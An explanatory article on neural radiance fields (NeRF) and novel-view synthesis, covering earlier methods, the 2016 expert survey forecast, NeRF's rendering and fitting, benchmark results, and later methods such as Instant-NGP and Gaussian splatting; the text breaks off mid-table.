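# Neural radiance fields (NeRF) and the rendering of scenes from new viewpoints

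## View synthesis before 2020 and the 2016 expert forecast

Novel-view synthesis means making an image of a scene from a position where nobody took a photograph. A program uses ordinary photographs or video frames of a real scene to infer some of its three-dimensional structure, then computes what a camera would have captured from the new position. Researchers in computer graphics and computer vision have worked on the problem since the early 1990s, for uses including virtual reality and street maps. In March 2020, researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and UC San Diego published a method called the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which fits a small neural network to photographs of one scene and renders new views from that network. In 2016, a group of forecasters had asked several hundred machine learning researchers about the future of AI, including when something very like this would become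 possible. NeRF could therefore help test how well experts foresee progress in their own field.

### What view synthesis involves

Someone might film a walk through a house, from the front door along the hall to the kitchen, and then want a video that starts at the back door and enters the hall from the other end, a route nobody filmed. Cropping and stretching the old frames won't produce it, because the parts of a scene change differently as the viewpoint moves. A nearby chair shifts across the picture faster than the wall behind it, hidden parts of the wall come into view, and the reflection of a window slides along the worktop. A program has to reproduce these changes correctly in every frame and keep them consistent from one frame to the next, or the video flickers.

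Nearly every method begins with the camera pose of each photograph, meaning the camera's position and orientation when it took the picture. An ordinary video file doesn't contain the poses, so the program computes them by structure from motion. It picks out distinctive details, such as the corner of a picture frame, and finds the same details in other images. Then it solves for the camera poses and 3D points that would put every matched detail where it appears in each image. The result is one pose per photograph and a cloud of 3D points that is too sparse to serve as a model of the house.

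Camera pose estimation already worked well by the time of the survey. Resch (2015) reported high-quality alignment of videos with thousands of frames, and traced the technique from early feature tracking to very large, unordered photo collections. In *NeRF*, Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) used an existing package, COLMAP, to get the poses for their real photographs.

To check a rendered image one needs a real photograph from the same spot. Researchers therefore keep some photographs out of the fitting, render the scene from those camera poses, and compare the results with these held-out views. One standard set of computer-generated scenes, which Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe in a review also titled *NeRF*, has 100 views of each object for fitting and 200 for testing. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

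$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here MAX is the largest value a pixel can take (255 in an ordinary 8-bit image) and MSE is the average squared difference between the rendered pixels and the real ones. A higher PSNR is better. A typical error of 10 levels out of 255 gives about 28 dB and an error of 5 levels about 34 dB, so halving the error adds roughly 6 dB. Because PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, a sharp image that is shifted by one pixel can score worse than a blurry one. Researchers therefore usually report other measures as well, including one that compares the features a trained neural network extracts from each image.

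A more basic problem in the house example is that the held-out frames come from the original walk, perhaps a step away from frames the program used. The new video consists of off-path views, from positions far from the original route, and no photographs exist to compare them with unless someone goes back and takes them. A method can therefore do very well on held-out frames and still render views badly three metres to the side.

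### Methods before 2020

One early idea was to do without a 3D model. In *NeRFs*, a history of the field, NeRF co-author Ramamoorthi (2023) dates the problem to a 1993 paper by Chen and Williams on interpolating between views. Work on light fields followed in the mid-1990s. This approach takes so many photographs that any new line of sight falls between recorded ones and can be interpolated from them. The results are photorealistic if the photographs are dense enough, but capturing a house this way would require a camera practically everywhere. In 2000 Chai and colleagues showed formally that knowing the depth of a scene greatly reduces the number of photographs needed, and that the more accurate the depth, the fewer photographs are needed. After that, researchers mostly debated what kind of geometry to use.

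The obvious choice is a mesh, a surface made of triangles. Photogrammetry software takes the camera poses from structure from motion, compares small patches across neighbouring photographs to estimate depth, joins the depths into a mesh and pastes the photographs onto it. Any graphics card can then draw the house from any viewpoint. Matching the patches is the weak point. A patch of plain white wall looks like every other patch of the wall, so the software can't tell which match is correct. A highlight on a kettle moves when the camera moves, and software that treats it as a fixed mark puts the metal at the wrong depth. Chair legs and leaves are only a few pixels wide, so a patch that covers one also includes the background.

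These mistakes cause further errors. Ramamoorthi's example is an early voxel method, in which one wrong decision about what is solid changes what the program treats as visible to each camera, and so corrupts the structure it recovers afterwards. Reflections also tend to be wrong when the surface is wrong. Researchers had tried to repair meshes by adjusting the triangles until the rendered images matched the photographs, but Mildenhall and colleagues describe that kind of optimisation as often difficult, probably because it gets stuck in poor solutions. It also needs a starting mesh with the right number of holes and separate pieces, which nobody has for an unfamiliar room.

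Image-based rendering relies less on accurate geometry. The program keeps the original images, uses a rough 3D model only to warp the nearest few photographs into the new viewpoint, and blends them. Since the colours come from real photographs, the result can look very convincing near the original camera positions.

*First-person Hyperlapse Videos* (Kopf, Cohen and Szeliski, 2014) shows how far this approach had got before the survey. The researchers wanted to speed up helmet-camera footage of climbing and cycling, which becomes unwatchable when frames are simply skipped because the shaking gets worse. Their program reconstructed the camera's path in 3D, along with a rough surface for every frame. It then planned a new, smooth path and built each output frame by rendering, stitching and blending pieces of selected source frames. According to *Hyperlapse* (2014), published by Microsoft, where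 the researchers worked, this at first took several hours per video on a computer cluster. Faster algorithms let the program run on a single PC, though the team was still trying to reduce visual artifacts.

By 2014, a system could already take in a video, recover a partial 3D model and produce a realistic video along a different camera path, which makes it hard to date the whole capability to 2020. However, Kopf and colleagues constrained the new path to pass near the input cameras and to look in directions that the footage could support. That was enough to smooth out a video of a bicycle ride, but not to show the hall from the other end.

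*Deep Blending for Free-Viewpoint Image-Based Rendering* (Hedman and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network to decide how much each photograph should contribute to a pixel. Earlier systems had used hand-written rules, which had to cope with differences in resolution and with surfaces missing from the 3D model. Hedman and colleagues removed one photograph at a time from a scene and trained the network to reproduce it from the others. A viewer could move around interactively, and the improvement over earlier methods was largest far from the input cameras.

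That improved on earlier methods, but the same paper calls free movement of the viewpoint "a standing challenge". The network also needed decent geometry, which Hedman and colleagues had to get by combining two reconstructions, one more accurate and the other more complete. *Hybrid Image-based Rendering for Free-view Synthesis* (2021) still set out to fix the old faults of visible colour seams and errors in the reconstructed geometry.

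Other groups used neural networks to produce the scene representation itself. *Local Light Field Fusion* (2019), which several of NeRF's creators had worked on, turned each photograph into a stack of flat, partly transparent layers at different depths. Near the original position, the layers shift against one another as the viewpoint moves, which gives a good impression of depth. From the side, they would look like a row of cardboard cut-outs. Each stack therefore covers only a limited range of views, and the method blends neighbouring stacks to extend it. The paper also gave users a rule for how densely to photograph a scene, which earlier methods had left to trial and error.

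Voxel grids divide space into small cubes, each with a colour and an opacity, and have no preferred viewing direction. They can represent fuzzy and complicated shapes, and are easy to adjust gradually to match the photographs. But detailed scenes require very large grids. A grid with 512 cells along each edge has about 134 million cells, and if it covers a house ten metres across, each cell is about two centimetres wide. Reducing that to one centimetre multiplies the number of cells by eight. Mildenhall and colleagues identify the storage and computing time required as the fundamental limit of such methods. NeRF avoids this limit by storing the volume in the weights of a neural network. Some networks already stored shapes this way before 2020, but they had worked only for simple objects and their renderings were too smooth.

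### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with academics at Oxford and Yale. They wrote to all 1,634 authors they could contact from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two leading venues for machine learning, and 352 (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*). The respondents were experts in machine learning in general, and Hyper-lapse had appeared at a graphics conference, so there is no particular reason to think that most of them knew how far such work had come.

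The questionnaire included 32 narrow tasks. In the one labelled "Video scene", a system gets a short video and must build a 3D model from it. With that model it must then produce a second video, which has to be "realistic", "of the same scene" and filmed from a "substantially different" angle. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the example of creating a video of a walk through a house from another video "taking a very different path through the house".

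A few still images would not satisfy the wording, and neither would a camera path close to the original, which on a plain reading rules out Hyper-lapse. But nobody defined "realistic" or said who should judge it. It is also unclear whether the new path may pass surfaces that the original video never showed, as a very different path through a house almost certainly would. The wording sets no limit on computing time.

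AI Impacts told respondents to call a task "feasible" once a lab with top-level resources could get it working in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to. A task can therefore become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it, so the publication date of a successful system is only the latest date by which the task became feasible.

AI Impacts put the question in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues write 10, 25 and 50 in their description of the method, but the published question has 20.) Counting from the middle of 2016, the answers come to these dates:

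| Forecast | Answer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a given chance, medians | 10% after 5 years | mid-2021 |
| | 50% after 10 years | mid-2026 |
| | 90% after 20 years | mid-2036 |
| Chance within given years, medians | 50% within 10 years | mid-2026 |
| | 70% within 20 years | mid-2036 |
| | 99% within 50 years | mid-2066 |
| Combined estimate | 50% after 11.6 years | about the start of 2028 |

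These numbers come from few people. Each respondent saw four tasks drawn at random, and 42 got this one, so each set of medians comes from about twenty answers if the split was even. Respondents also answered quickly; the invitation page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* estimates 12 minutes for the entire survey. The medians of 5, 10 and 20 years are exactly the same as for five other tasks, including transcribing speech in a noisy room, writing a Top 40 song and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. This strongly suggests that people picked round numbers.

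Both ways of asking give even odds at ten years, so the 11.6 needs some explanation. It comes from a different calculation. Grace and colleagues took the three numbers from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve to them (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution), which gives that person's probability $F_i(t)$ that the task will be feasible within $t$ years. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents, with both ways of asking pooled, and looked for the time at which the average reaches one half:

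$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t), \qquad F(t) = 0.5$$

An average, unlike a median, depends on how pessimistic the pessimists are. If three hypothetical respondents put the chance of success within ten years at 60%, 50% and 5%, the median is 50% but the average is only 38%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after the ten-year mark. The fitting can also shift the results slightly, because a gamma curve has two adjustable parameters and generally won't pass through three given points.

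The difference between the two groups probably lengthens the delay. They agree at ten years, but at twenty years one group's median is 90% and the other's is 70%. The pooled forecast therefore rises by about three percentage points a year after year ten. If the average probability at ten years was around 45%, it would reach 50% at about 11.6 years. This is a rough reconstruction from the medians, but it shows that a small disagreement could account for the gap. Across the survey, people gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

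The paper's table also lists 11.6 under "median (years)", but AI Impacts notes that "median" there means the point where the averaged curve reaches 50%. The middle respondent's answer was ten years. The date by which the experts gave a 50% chance is therefore mid-2026 if one uses the middle answer, or the start of 2028 if one uses the averaged curve.

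## How the 2020 NeRF method works and what it achieved

Mildenhall and colleagues published NeRF less than four years after the survey. NeRF's network takes any point in the scene and any viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. The program combines many of these colours and densities into an image, compares it with a real photograph, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

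### From points in space to a pixel

A radiance field is a function that gives, for each point in space and each viewing direction, the colour of the light sent that way, together with the volume density at that point. Volume density is how strongly the point blocks and emits light. It is close to zero in empty air and high at the surface of a table. NeRF represents this function with a network $F_\Theta$:

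$$F_\Theta : (\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{d}) \to (\mathbf{c}, \sigma)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the position, $\mathbf{d}$ the viewing direction, $\mathbf{c}$ the colour as amounts of red, green and blue, $\sigma$ the density, and $\Theta$ the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. The network is a multilayer perceptron, a simple type in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

To compute a pixel's colour, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and queries the network at points along it. It then adds up the colours, weighting each by the density at that point and by how much the density in front of it blocks the view. This is volume rendering, which computer graphics researchers had used since the 1980s.

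Tagliasacchi and Mildenhall (2022), in *Volume Rendering Digest (for NeRF)*, derive the formula by treating the scene as a cloud of tiny glowing particles. The density is then the chance, per unit of distance, that the ray hits a particle. Let $T(t)$ be the probability that the ray reaches distance $t$ without hitting anything. It survives a further tiny step $dt$ with probability $1-\sigma(t)\,dt$, so

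$$T(t+dt) = T(t)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(t)\,dt\bigr) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T'(t) = -\sigma(t)\,T(t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T(t) = \exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\sigma(s)\,ds\right)$$

The probability density for stopping at exactly $t$ is $w(t) = T(t)\,\sigma(t)$. The pixel's colour is the average colour over all the places where the ray might stop:

$$C(\mathbf{r}) = \int_{t_n}^{t_f} w(t)\,\mathbf{c}(t)\,dt$$

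In this equation $\mathbf{r}$ is the ray, $\mathbf{c}(t)$ is the colour at distance $t$ along it, as seen from the camera, and $t_n$ and $t_f$ are the nearest and farthest distances considered. The program can only query a limited number of points, so it treats density and colour as constant from one sample to the next, which turns the integral into a sum:

$$\hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \exp\left(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\right)$$

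The distance from sample $i$ to the next is $\delta_i$, the opacity of that segment is $\alpha_i$, and $T_i$ is the fraction of light that passes through everything in front of the segment. The weight of each sample's colour is $w_i = T_i\,\alpha_i$.

For a ray with three samples one unit apart and densities of 0.1, 2 and 5, the sum works out as follows:

| Sample | Density $\sigma_i$ | Opacity $\alpha_i$ | Light getting through $T_i$ | Weight $w_i$ |
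|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

The weights add up to 0.9992. The remaining 0.0008 is the chance that the ray passes through all three segments, and it becomes the weight of the background. If the samples are white, red and blue in that order, the pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.22, which make a slightly washed-out red.

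The third sample is the densest but contributes only an eighth of the colour, because the second sample hides most of it. For a camera on the opposite side, the samples come in reverse order, so the blue one gets a weight of 0.993 and the pixel is almost pure blue. The formula therefore handles occlusion without the firm early decisions about visibility that caused trouble for older voxel methods.

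A solid surface is a place where density rises from near zero to a high value over a short distance. If the first sample had a density of 0 and the second a density of 20, the second would get nearly all the weight. Density doesn't have to jump sharply, so the same formula can also represent a leaf edge that covers half a pixel.

NeRF treats objects such as tables and kettles as if they emitted light, although they actually reflect it. Ramamoorthi explains that this is possible when the lighting is fixed, because the illumination can be "baked in" to the scene. As a result, NeRF can't show the room with the lamp switched off.

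### Fitting the network

The network starts with random weights. In each round, the program picks 4,096 pixels at random from all the photographs, renders the ray for each, and adds up the squared differences from the true colours:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\mathbf{r}} \left\|\hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) - C(\mathbf{r})\right\|^2$$

It then applies gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is possible because the whole calculation, from weights to pixel, is smooth. On the ray above, raising the second density slightly would add some red and remove almost exactly as much blue, so if the pixel in the photograph is bluer, lowering that density would reduce the error. With a mesh, a ray either hits a triangle or misses it, and the colour can jump as an edge crosses the ray. Tagliasacchi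 and Mildenhall present the particle cloud as a way to avoid this problem.

The program receives no distance measurements. A red pixel in one photograph could come from a red object at any distance along that pixel's ray. But other photographs show the same object along different rays, and a dense red region where the rays cross matches all the photographs.

Mildenhall and colleagues trained the network for 100,000 to 300,000 rounds per scene, which took one to two days on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor. For a scene with 100 photographs of 800 by 800 pixels, the program used each pixel about 6 to 19 times.

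### The main design choices

The colour at a point has to depend on the viewing direction, because highlights move with the viewer, but the density should not, because the scene has the same shape from every viewpoint. The network therefore computes the density before it uses the viewing direction. Eight layers of 256 units process the position alone and produce the density, along with 256 other numbers. A smaller layer then combines those numbers with the viewing direction to produce the colour.

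The network could still fit every photograph with the wrong shape, a problem that Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) analysed in *NeRF++*. Even if the density described a plain sphere instead of the real object, the network could reproduce the photographs by giving each point on the sphere a different colour for each camera. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created this failure using 50 images of a toy bulldozer. The sphere matched those images very well but produced very poor images from new viewpoints.

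They think ordinary NeRF avoids this because a wrong shape needs colours that change rapidly with direction, which the small second stage can't easily produce. When they replaced the network with one that treats position and direction alike, PSNR on held-out views of three scenes fell by 2 to 7 dB. This supports their explanation, but the replacement also encoded direction in more detail, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the network's layout.

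Fine detail requires another step. Two points a centimetre apart in a ten-metre house have almost the same coordinates, and a plain network tends to give them almost the same colour and density, so the images come out blurry. NeRF uses positional encoding, which replaces each coordinate $p$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with sines and cosines of rising frequency:

$$\gamma(p) = \bigl(\sin(2^0\pi p), \cos(2^0\pi p), \ldots, \sin(2^{L-1}\pi p), \cos(2^{L-1}\pi p)\bigr)$$

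For position, $L$ is 10. The slowest wave goes through one cycle across the whole scene and the fastest goes through 512, which is one cycle every two centimetres in the house. Moving a centimetre changes the raw coordinate by only a thousandth of its range, but it moves the fastest wave through half a cycle, so the network can easily tell the two points apart. For direction, $L$ is only 4.

Mildenhall and colleagues adopted positional encoding because it worked. A few months later, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, using a theory that approximates the training of very wide networks as a linear process. In this approximation, the error splits into components, from broad shapes to fine texture. Component $i$ shrinks over $t$ rounds of training roughly as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i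 t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ sets how fast that component is learned. In a plain network, $\lambda_i$ falls so steeply for finer components that the texture practically never appears. The encoding raises these values. If it raises them too far, the network fits the training points but adds false detail between them. In a simplified version of NeRF, positional encoding increased PSNR from 22.4 to 25.3 dB.

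Most of a ray runs through empty air or behind a surface, so sampling it evenly wastes computation. The program therefore fits two networks at once. It first queries a coarse network at 64 points, one chosen at random from each of 64 equal stretches of the ray. It then uses the resulting weights as probabilities for placing 128 more points. On the three-sample ray, about 100 of these would land in the second segment, 16 in the third and 12 in the first. The fine network processes all 192 points and produces the final colour. Gradient descent reduces the combined error of both networks' renderings, because the coarse weights are useful only if they are roughly right.

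Mildenhall and colleagues measured the effect of these choices by refitting eight computer-generated objects with parts of the method removed or changed. The table also gives LPIPS, the score based on a trained network's features (lower is better).

| Version | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 100 photographs | 31.01 | 0.081 |
| Colour independent of direction | 27.66 | 0.117 |
| No positional encoding | 28.77 | 0.108 |
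| No coarse-to-fine sampling | 30.06 | 0.109 |
| None of the three | 26.67 | 0.136 |
| 5 frequencies for position | 30.59 | 0.088 |
| 15 frequencies for position | 30.81 | 0.096 |
| 50 photographs | 29.79 | 0.096 |
| 25 photographs | 27.78 | 0.107 |

Letting colour vary with viewing direction matters most, especially for shiny objects. Without it, a scene made up of different materials loses 4.7 dB, while the toy bulldozer loses 2.6 dB. Coarse-to-fine sampling adds about 1 dB for the same number of network queries, since the full method uses 64 plus 192 per ray and the version without it used 256. Going from 10 to 15 frequencies makes the results slightly worse, perhaps because the photographs contain no finer detail to fit.

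### Results

Mildenhall and colleagues tested the method on three sets of scenes. The simplest has four matt computer-generated objects, each with 479 images for fitting and 1,000 for testing. The second has the eight objects from the table, with complicated shapes and realistic materials. The third has eight real scenes photographed with a handheld phone, including a fern, a room and a T-rex skeleton. Each real scene has only 20 to 62 photographs, and the researchers kept one in eight for testing.

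The 2020 paper compared NeRF with three recent methods. Scene Representation Networks also stores the scene in a network, but finds a single surface point for each ray. Neural Volumes uses a voxel grid with 128 cells along each edge. Local Light Field Fusion, the earlier method of stacked layers, uses a network already trained on many other scenes.

| Method | Matt objects, PSNR | Realistic objects, PSNR | Real scenes, PSNR | Real scenes, LPIPS |
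|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Representation Networks | 33.20 | 22.26 | 22.84 | 0.378 |
| Neural Volumes | 29.62 | 26.05 | – | – |
| Local Light Field Fusion | 34.38 | 24.88 | 24.13 | 0.212 |
| NeRF | 40.15 | 31.01 | 26.50 | 0.250 |

On the realistic objects, NeRF's PSNR is 5 dB higher than the next best method's, so its squared error is about a third as large. It also scores higher with 25 photographs than any of the other methods do with 100. Even without its three refinements, its PSNR is slightly higher than that of Neural Volumes, so much of the advantage probably comes from the basic idea of fitting a continuous volume.

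The synthetic comparison puts Local Light Field Fusion at a disadvantage, though, because that method is meant for photographs in which objects shift by at most 64 pixels from one to the next, and in the synthetic scenes they shift by as much as 400 to 500. The real scenes are the kind it was designed for, and there NeRF leads by only 2.4 dB and has the worse LPIPS score. NeRF's typical error on the real scenes is about 12 levels out of 255, and its results range from 32.7 dB for a room to 20.4 dB for some orchids.

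Local Light Field Fusion blends separate models as the camera moves, which can make the picture change visibly between frames. NeRF renders every frame from one model. Consistency between frames matters a great deal for video, but Mildenhall and colleagues give no score for it and instead urge readers to watch their supplementary video.

Other researchers have reproduced the numbers. Yu, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (*Plenoxels*, 2021) ran a faster implementation of NeRF with a small bug fixed and got 31.85 dB on the realistic objects and 26.71 dB on the real scenes.

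The fitted model takes up roughly 5 MB, less than the photographs themselves, because each of its two networks has only about 600,000 weights at four bytes per weight. Local Light Field Fusion needs over 15 GB for one of the synthetic scenes, but it can process a small set of photographs in under ten minutes, while NeRF takes a day or more. Rendering each image with NeRF requires 150 to 200 million network queries, or about 30 seconds on the V100, so a ten-second video at 30 frames per second would take two and a half hours.

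### Limits

NeRF assumes that nothing changes between photographs. If a person walks through the room or the sun goes behind a cloud, no single set of densities and colours fits all the images. *Learned Initializations for Optimizing Coordinate-Based Neural Representations* (2020) reports that a standard NeRF trained on tourist photographs of a landmark, taken in all kinds of light, learns a blurry version that roughly averages the conditions.

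The method also needs accurate camera poses. Mildenhall and colleagues used the exact poses from the graphics software for the synthetic objects, and estimated the poses for the real scenes using structure from motion. Only the results on real scenes therefore reflect the effect of pose errors.

These real scenes are all photographed roughly from the front. For the fern, someone stood before it and moved the phone a little between shots. To handle distant backgrounds, Mildenhall and colleagues used a coordinate system that squeezes everything from the nearest object to infinity into a box. Zhang and colleagues point out that this box covers only what a single reference camera can see, which restricts where a new camera can go. The paper's widest changes of viewpoint are therefore around synthetic objects on a plain white background.

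Scenes photographed from all the way around a real object are harder for NeRF, because the background is far away in every direction. The background comes out wrong if the model covers only the nearby area, but covering everything spreads the samples too far apart to capture detail. Zhang and colleagues tried NeRF on four large scenes like this, including a truck and a playground, and got only 16.6 to 21.6 dB, even with twice the usual number of samples. Modelling the background separately added 0.5 to 1.9 dB.

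They also compared new views between the input cameras with views outside them. On the three scenes from their network experiment, NeRF scored 4.5 to 5.7 dB lower on the outside views. Mildenhall and colleagues' tests would largely not show this drop, because their held-out views come from the same region as the views used for fitting.

### In what sense NeRF learns

NeRF fits a new network from scratch for every scene, an approach called per-scene optimisation. The network learns from pixels of that scene and then predicts how the scene looks from other positions. Training on other scenes, even similar ones, does not help it with a new one. The network is essentially a compressed copy of the scene, and it generalises only in the way that a smooth curve through some points gives values between them.

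A neural network may not be necessary. Yu and colleagues kept NeRF's rendering formula and gradient descent but stored density and colour in a voxel grid. They left out the empty cells and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring ones. They got 31.71 dB on the realistic objects and 26.29 dB on the real scenes, almost the same as NeRF, and concluded that the key element is the differentiable renderer.

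The grids still needed smooth blending between cells. With 256 cells along each edge, blending gave 30.6 dB, against 27.2 dB when each sample took the values of the nearest cell. This fits with Ramamoorthi's view that NeRF's lasting insight was the continuous volume.

Because NeRF uses no information from other scenes, it needs many photographs. *pixelNeRF* (2020) reports that NeRF performs poorly with three. In experiments with chairs, cars and lamps, *Learned Initializations for Optimizing Coordinate-Based Neural Representations* found that a network starting from random weights could not recover an object's shape from a single image, but a network could if its starting weights came from fitting other objects of the same kind. If no photograph shows the back of a sofa, nothing in the fitting determines the colour of the back, and a view from behind will show whatever the network happens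 to produce there.

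## Faster rendering and fewer photographs, 2021 to 2026

NeRF needed a day or more to fit a scene and about 30 seconds to render an image, and it did badly when the background stretched away in every direction. Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Mip-NeRF 360*, tackled the background. They left everything within a chosen distance of the scene's centre where it was, and squeezed everything beyond it into a surrounding shell:

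$$\mathrm{contract}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases}\mathbf{x} & \|\mathbf{x}\|\le 1\\[2pt] \left(2-\dfrac{1}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}\right)\dfrac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|} & \|\mathbf{x}\|>1\end{cases}$$

A point 2 units from the centre moves to 1.5, and a point 100 units away moves to 1.99, so a network that covers a ball of radius 2 covers the whole scene, with most of its detail near the centre. A small network that predicts only density chooses where to sample each ray, which leaves time for a much larger network to process the 32 points chosen. Barron and colleagues also penalised density spread out along a ray. This reduced "floaters", semi-transparent scraps in mid-air that help to match a few photographs but look like blurry clouds from other viewpoints. They tested the method on nine new scenes, five outdoors and four indoors, each with a detailed background around a central object or area.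 PSNR rose from 23.9 dB for NeRF to 27.7 dB, after about seven hours of fitting on a 32-core Google TPU. Researchers still use the nine scenes as a standard benchmark.

### Instant-NGP

NeRF spends most of its computing time on its network, because every query runs through all the weights and every round of fitting adjusts all of them. *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method known as Instant-NGP, which stores most of the information about the scene in tables instead of in the network. Each query reads only a few table entries.

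The program lays 16 grids over the scene. The coarsest has 16 cells along each edge and the finest typically has 2,048. Every cell corner in every grid has two adjustable numbers, called features. To query a point, the program finds the cell around it in each grid, reads the features at the cell's eight corners and interpolates between them, so that nearer corners count for more. That gives two numbers per grid, or 32 in total, which replace NeRF's sines and cosines. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units turns these 32 numbers into 16, one of which gives the density. A second network, with two hidden layers of the same size, combines the 16 numbers with the viewing direction to produce the colour. Gradient descent adjusts the features and the network weights together.

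The finest grid has about 8.6 billion corners, far too many to store. Müller and colleagues therefore gave each grid a table of limited size $T$. With $T = 2^{19}$, or about 524,000 entries, the five coarsest grids fit completely. For the others, a hash function converts a corner's whole-number coordinates into a position in the table:

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \bigl(x_1\pi_1 \oplus x_2\pi_2 \oplus x_3\pi_3\bigr) \bmod T$$

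Here $\pi_1$ is 1, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ are large prime numbers, and $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The function scatters the corners over the table almost at random. In the finest grid, about 16,000 corners share each entry, and the program does not separate them.

Sharing entries does little harm, mainly because most corners lie in empty air or inside solid objects. In one of Müller and colleagues' examples, only 2.6% of the cells in a grid of 128 cells per edge touched a visible surface, and the share shrinks as the cells get smaller. When several corners share an entry, gradient descent adjusts it by the average of their gradients. Points on a visible surface dominate that average because they strongly affect the pixel, while points in empty air have almost no gradient, so the entry ends up suiting the surface.

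Some surface points still collide, perhaps 25 per entry in the finest grid. But two points that collide there probably don't collide in the other grids, and never do in the coarsest ones. So the network receives a different set of 32 numbers for each point and can learn to tell them apart. Errors it can't correct appear as slight graininess.

On the eight computer-generated objects from the NeRF paper, using one consumer graphics card, Müller and colleagues got these results:

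| Method | Fitting time | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-NGP | 5 seconds | 29.26 |
| | 15 seconds | 31.41 |
| | 1 minute | 32.64 |
| | 5 minutes | 33.18 |
| Same software with NeRF's encoding and a larger network | 5 minutes | 30.06 |
| Original NeRF | a day or more | 31.01 |

Instant-NGP surpasses NeRF's image quality within 15 seconds of training. Part of the gain comes from efficient code and from skipping regions that a coarse map marks as empty, since NeRF's own encoding, run with the same software, nearly matches the original NeRF's quality in five minutes. Müller and colleagues credit the tables and the smaller network with a speed-up of 20 to 60 times. However, the small network is worse at reproducing complicated reflections. On the scene with the most complicated reflections, Instant-NGP scored about 1 dB lower than mip-NeRF, a slower 2021 refinement of NeRF.

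### Gaussian splatting

Instant-NGP still has to query many points along every ray. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) represents the scene as millions of soft coloured ellipsoids, called Gaussians, which a graphics processor can project directly onto the image.

The program starts by placing a small round Gaussian at each point in the sparse cloud that structure from motion produces. On three test scenes, starting from random positions instead lowered PSNR by an average of 5.6 dB.

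Each Gaussian has 59 adjustable numbers. Three give its centre $\boldsymbol\mu$, three the lengths of its axes, four its rotation and one its opacity. The other 48 describe a colour that varies smoothly with the viewing direction. The Gaussian is strongest at its centre and fades outwards:

$$G(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)\right), \qquad \Sigma = R\,S\,S^{T}R^{T}$$

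The matrix $S$ holds the axis lengths and $R$ holds the rotation. Adjusting $\Sigma$ directly by gradient descent could easily produce a matrix that doesn't describe any ellipsoid, so the program adjusts $S$ and $R$ instead and computes $\Sigma$ from them.

To render an image, the program first works out the shape of each Gaussian as the camera sees it:

$$\Sigma' = J\,W\,\Sigma\,W^{T}J^{T}$$

$W$ converts from the scene's coordinates to the camera's, and $J$ approximates the effect of perspective near the Gaussian. Dropping the row and column for depth leaves a flat, soft-edged ellipse, or splat. The program then divides the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, lists the splats that overlap each tile and sorts them by depth. Each pixel goes through its tile's list from front to back and adds up the colours:

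$$C = \sum_i \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the Gaussian's opacity multiplied by the strength of its splat at that pixel. If the front splat has an opacity of 0.8 and the pixel lies one standard deviation from its centre, $\alpha$ is 0.8 × 0.61, or 0.49. A splat behind it with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.51, or 0.46, which leaves 0.05 for everything further back. The calculation stops once the pixel is practically opaque.

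Fitting works much as it does in NeRF, but every 100 rounds the program changes the number of Gaussians. A strong pull on a Gaussian's position usually means the surrounding region is still wrong, so the program adds a copy beside the Gaussian if it is small or replaces it with two smaller ones if it is large. It also deletes Gaussians that have become almost transparent. Every 3,000 rounds, it sets all the opacities close to zero. Fitting then raises the useful ones again, but many floaters stay transparent, so the program deletes them. A finished scene has between one and five million Gaussians.

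Kerbl and colleagues compared the methods on the nine mip-NeRF 360 scenes:

| Method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Fitting time | Frames per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-NGP, larger version | 25.59 | 0.331 | 7.5 minutes | 9.4 | 48 MB |
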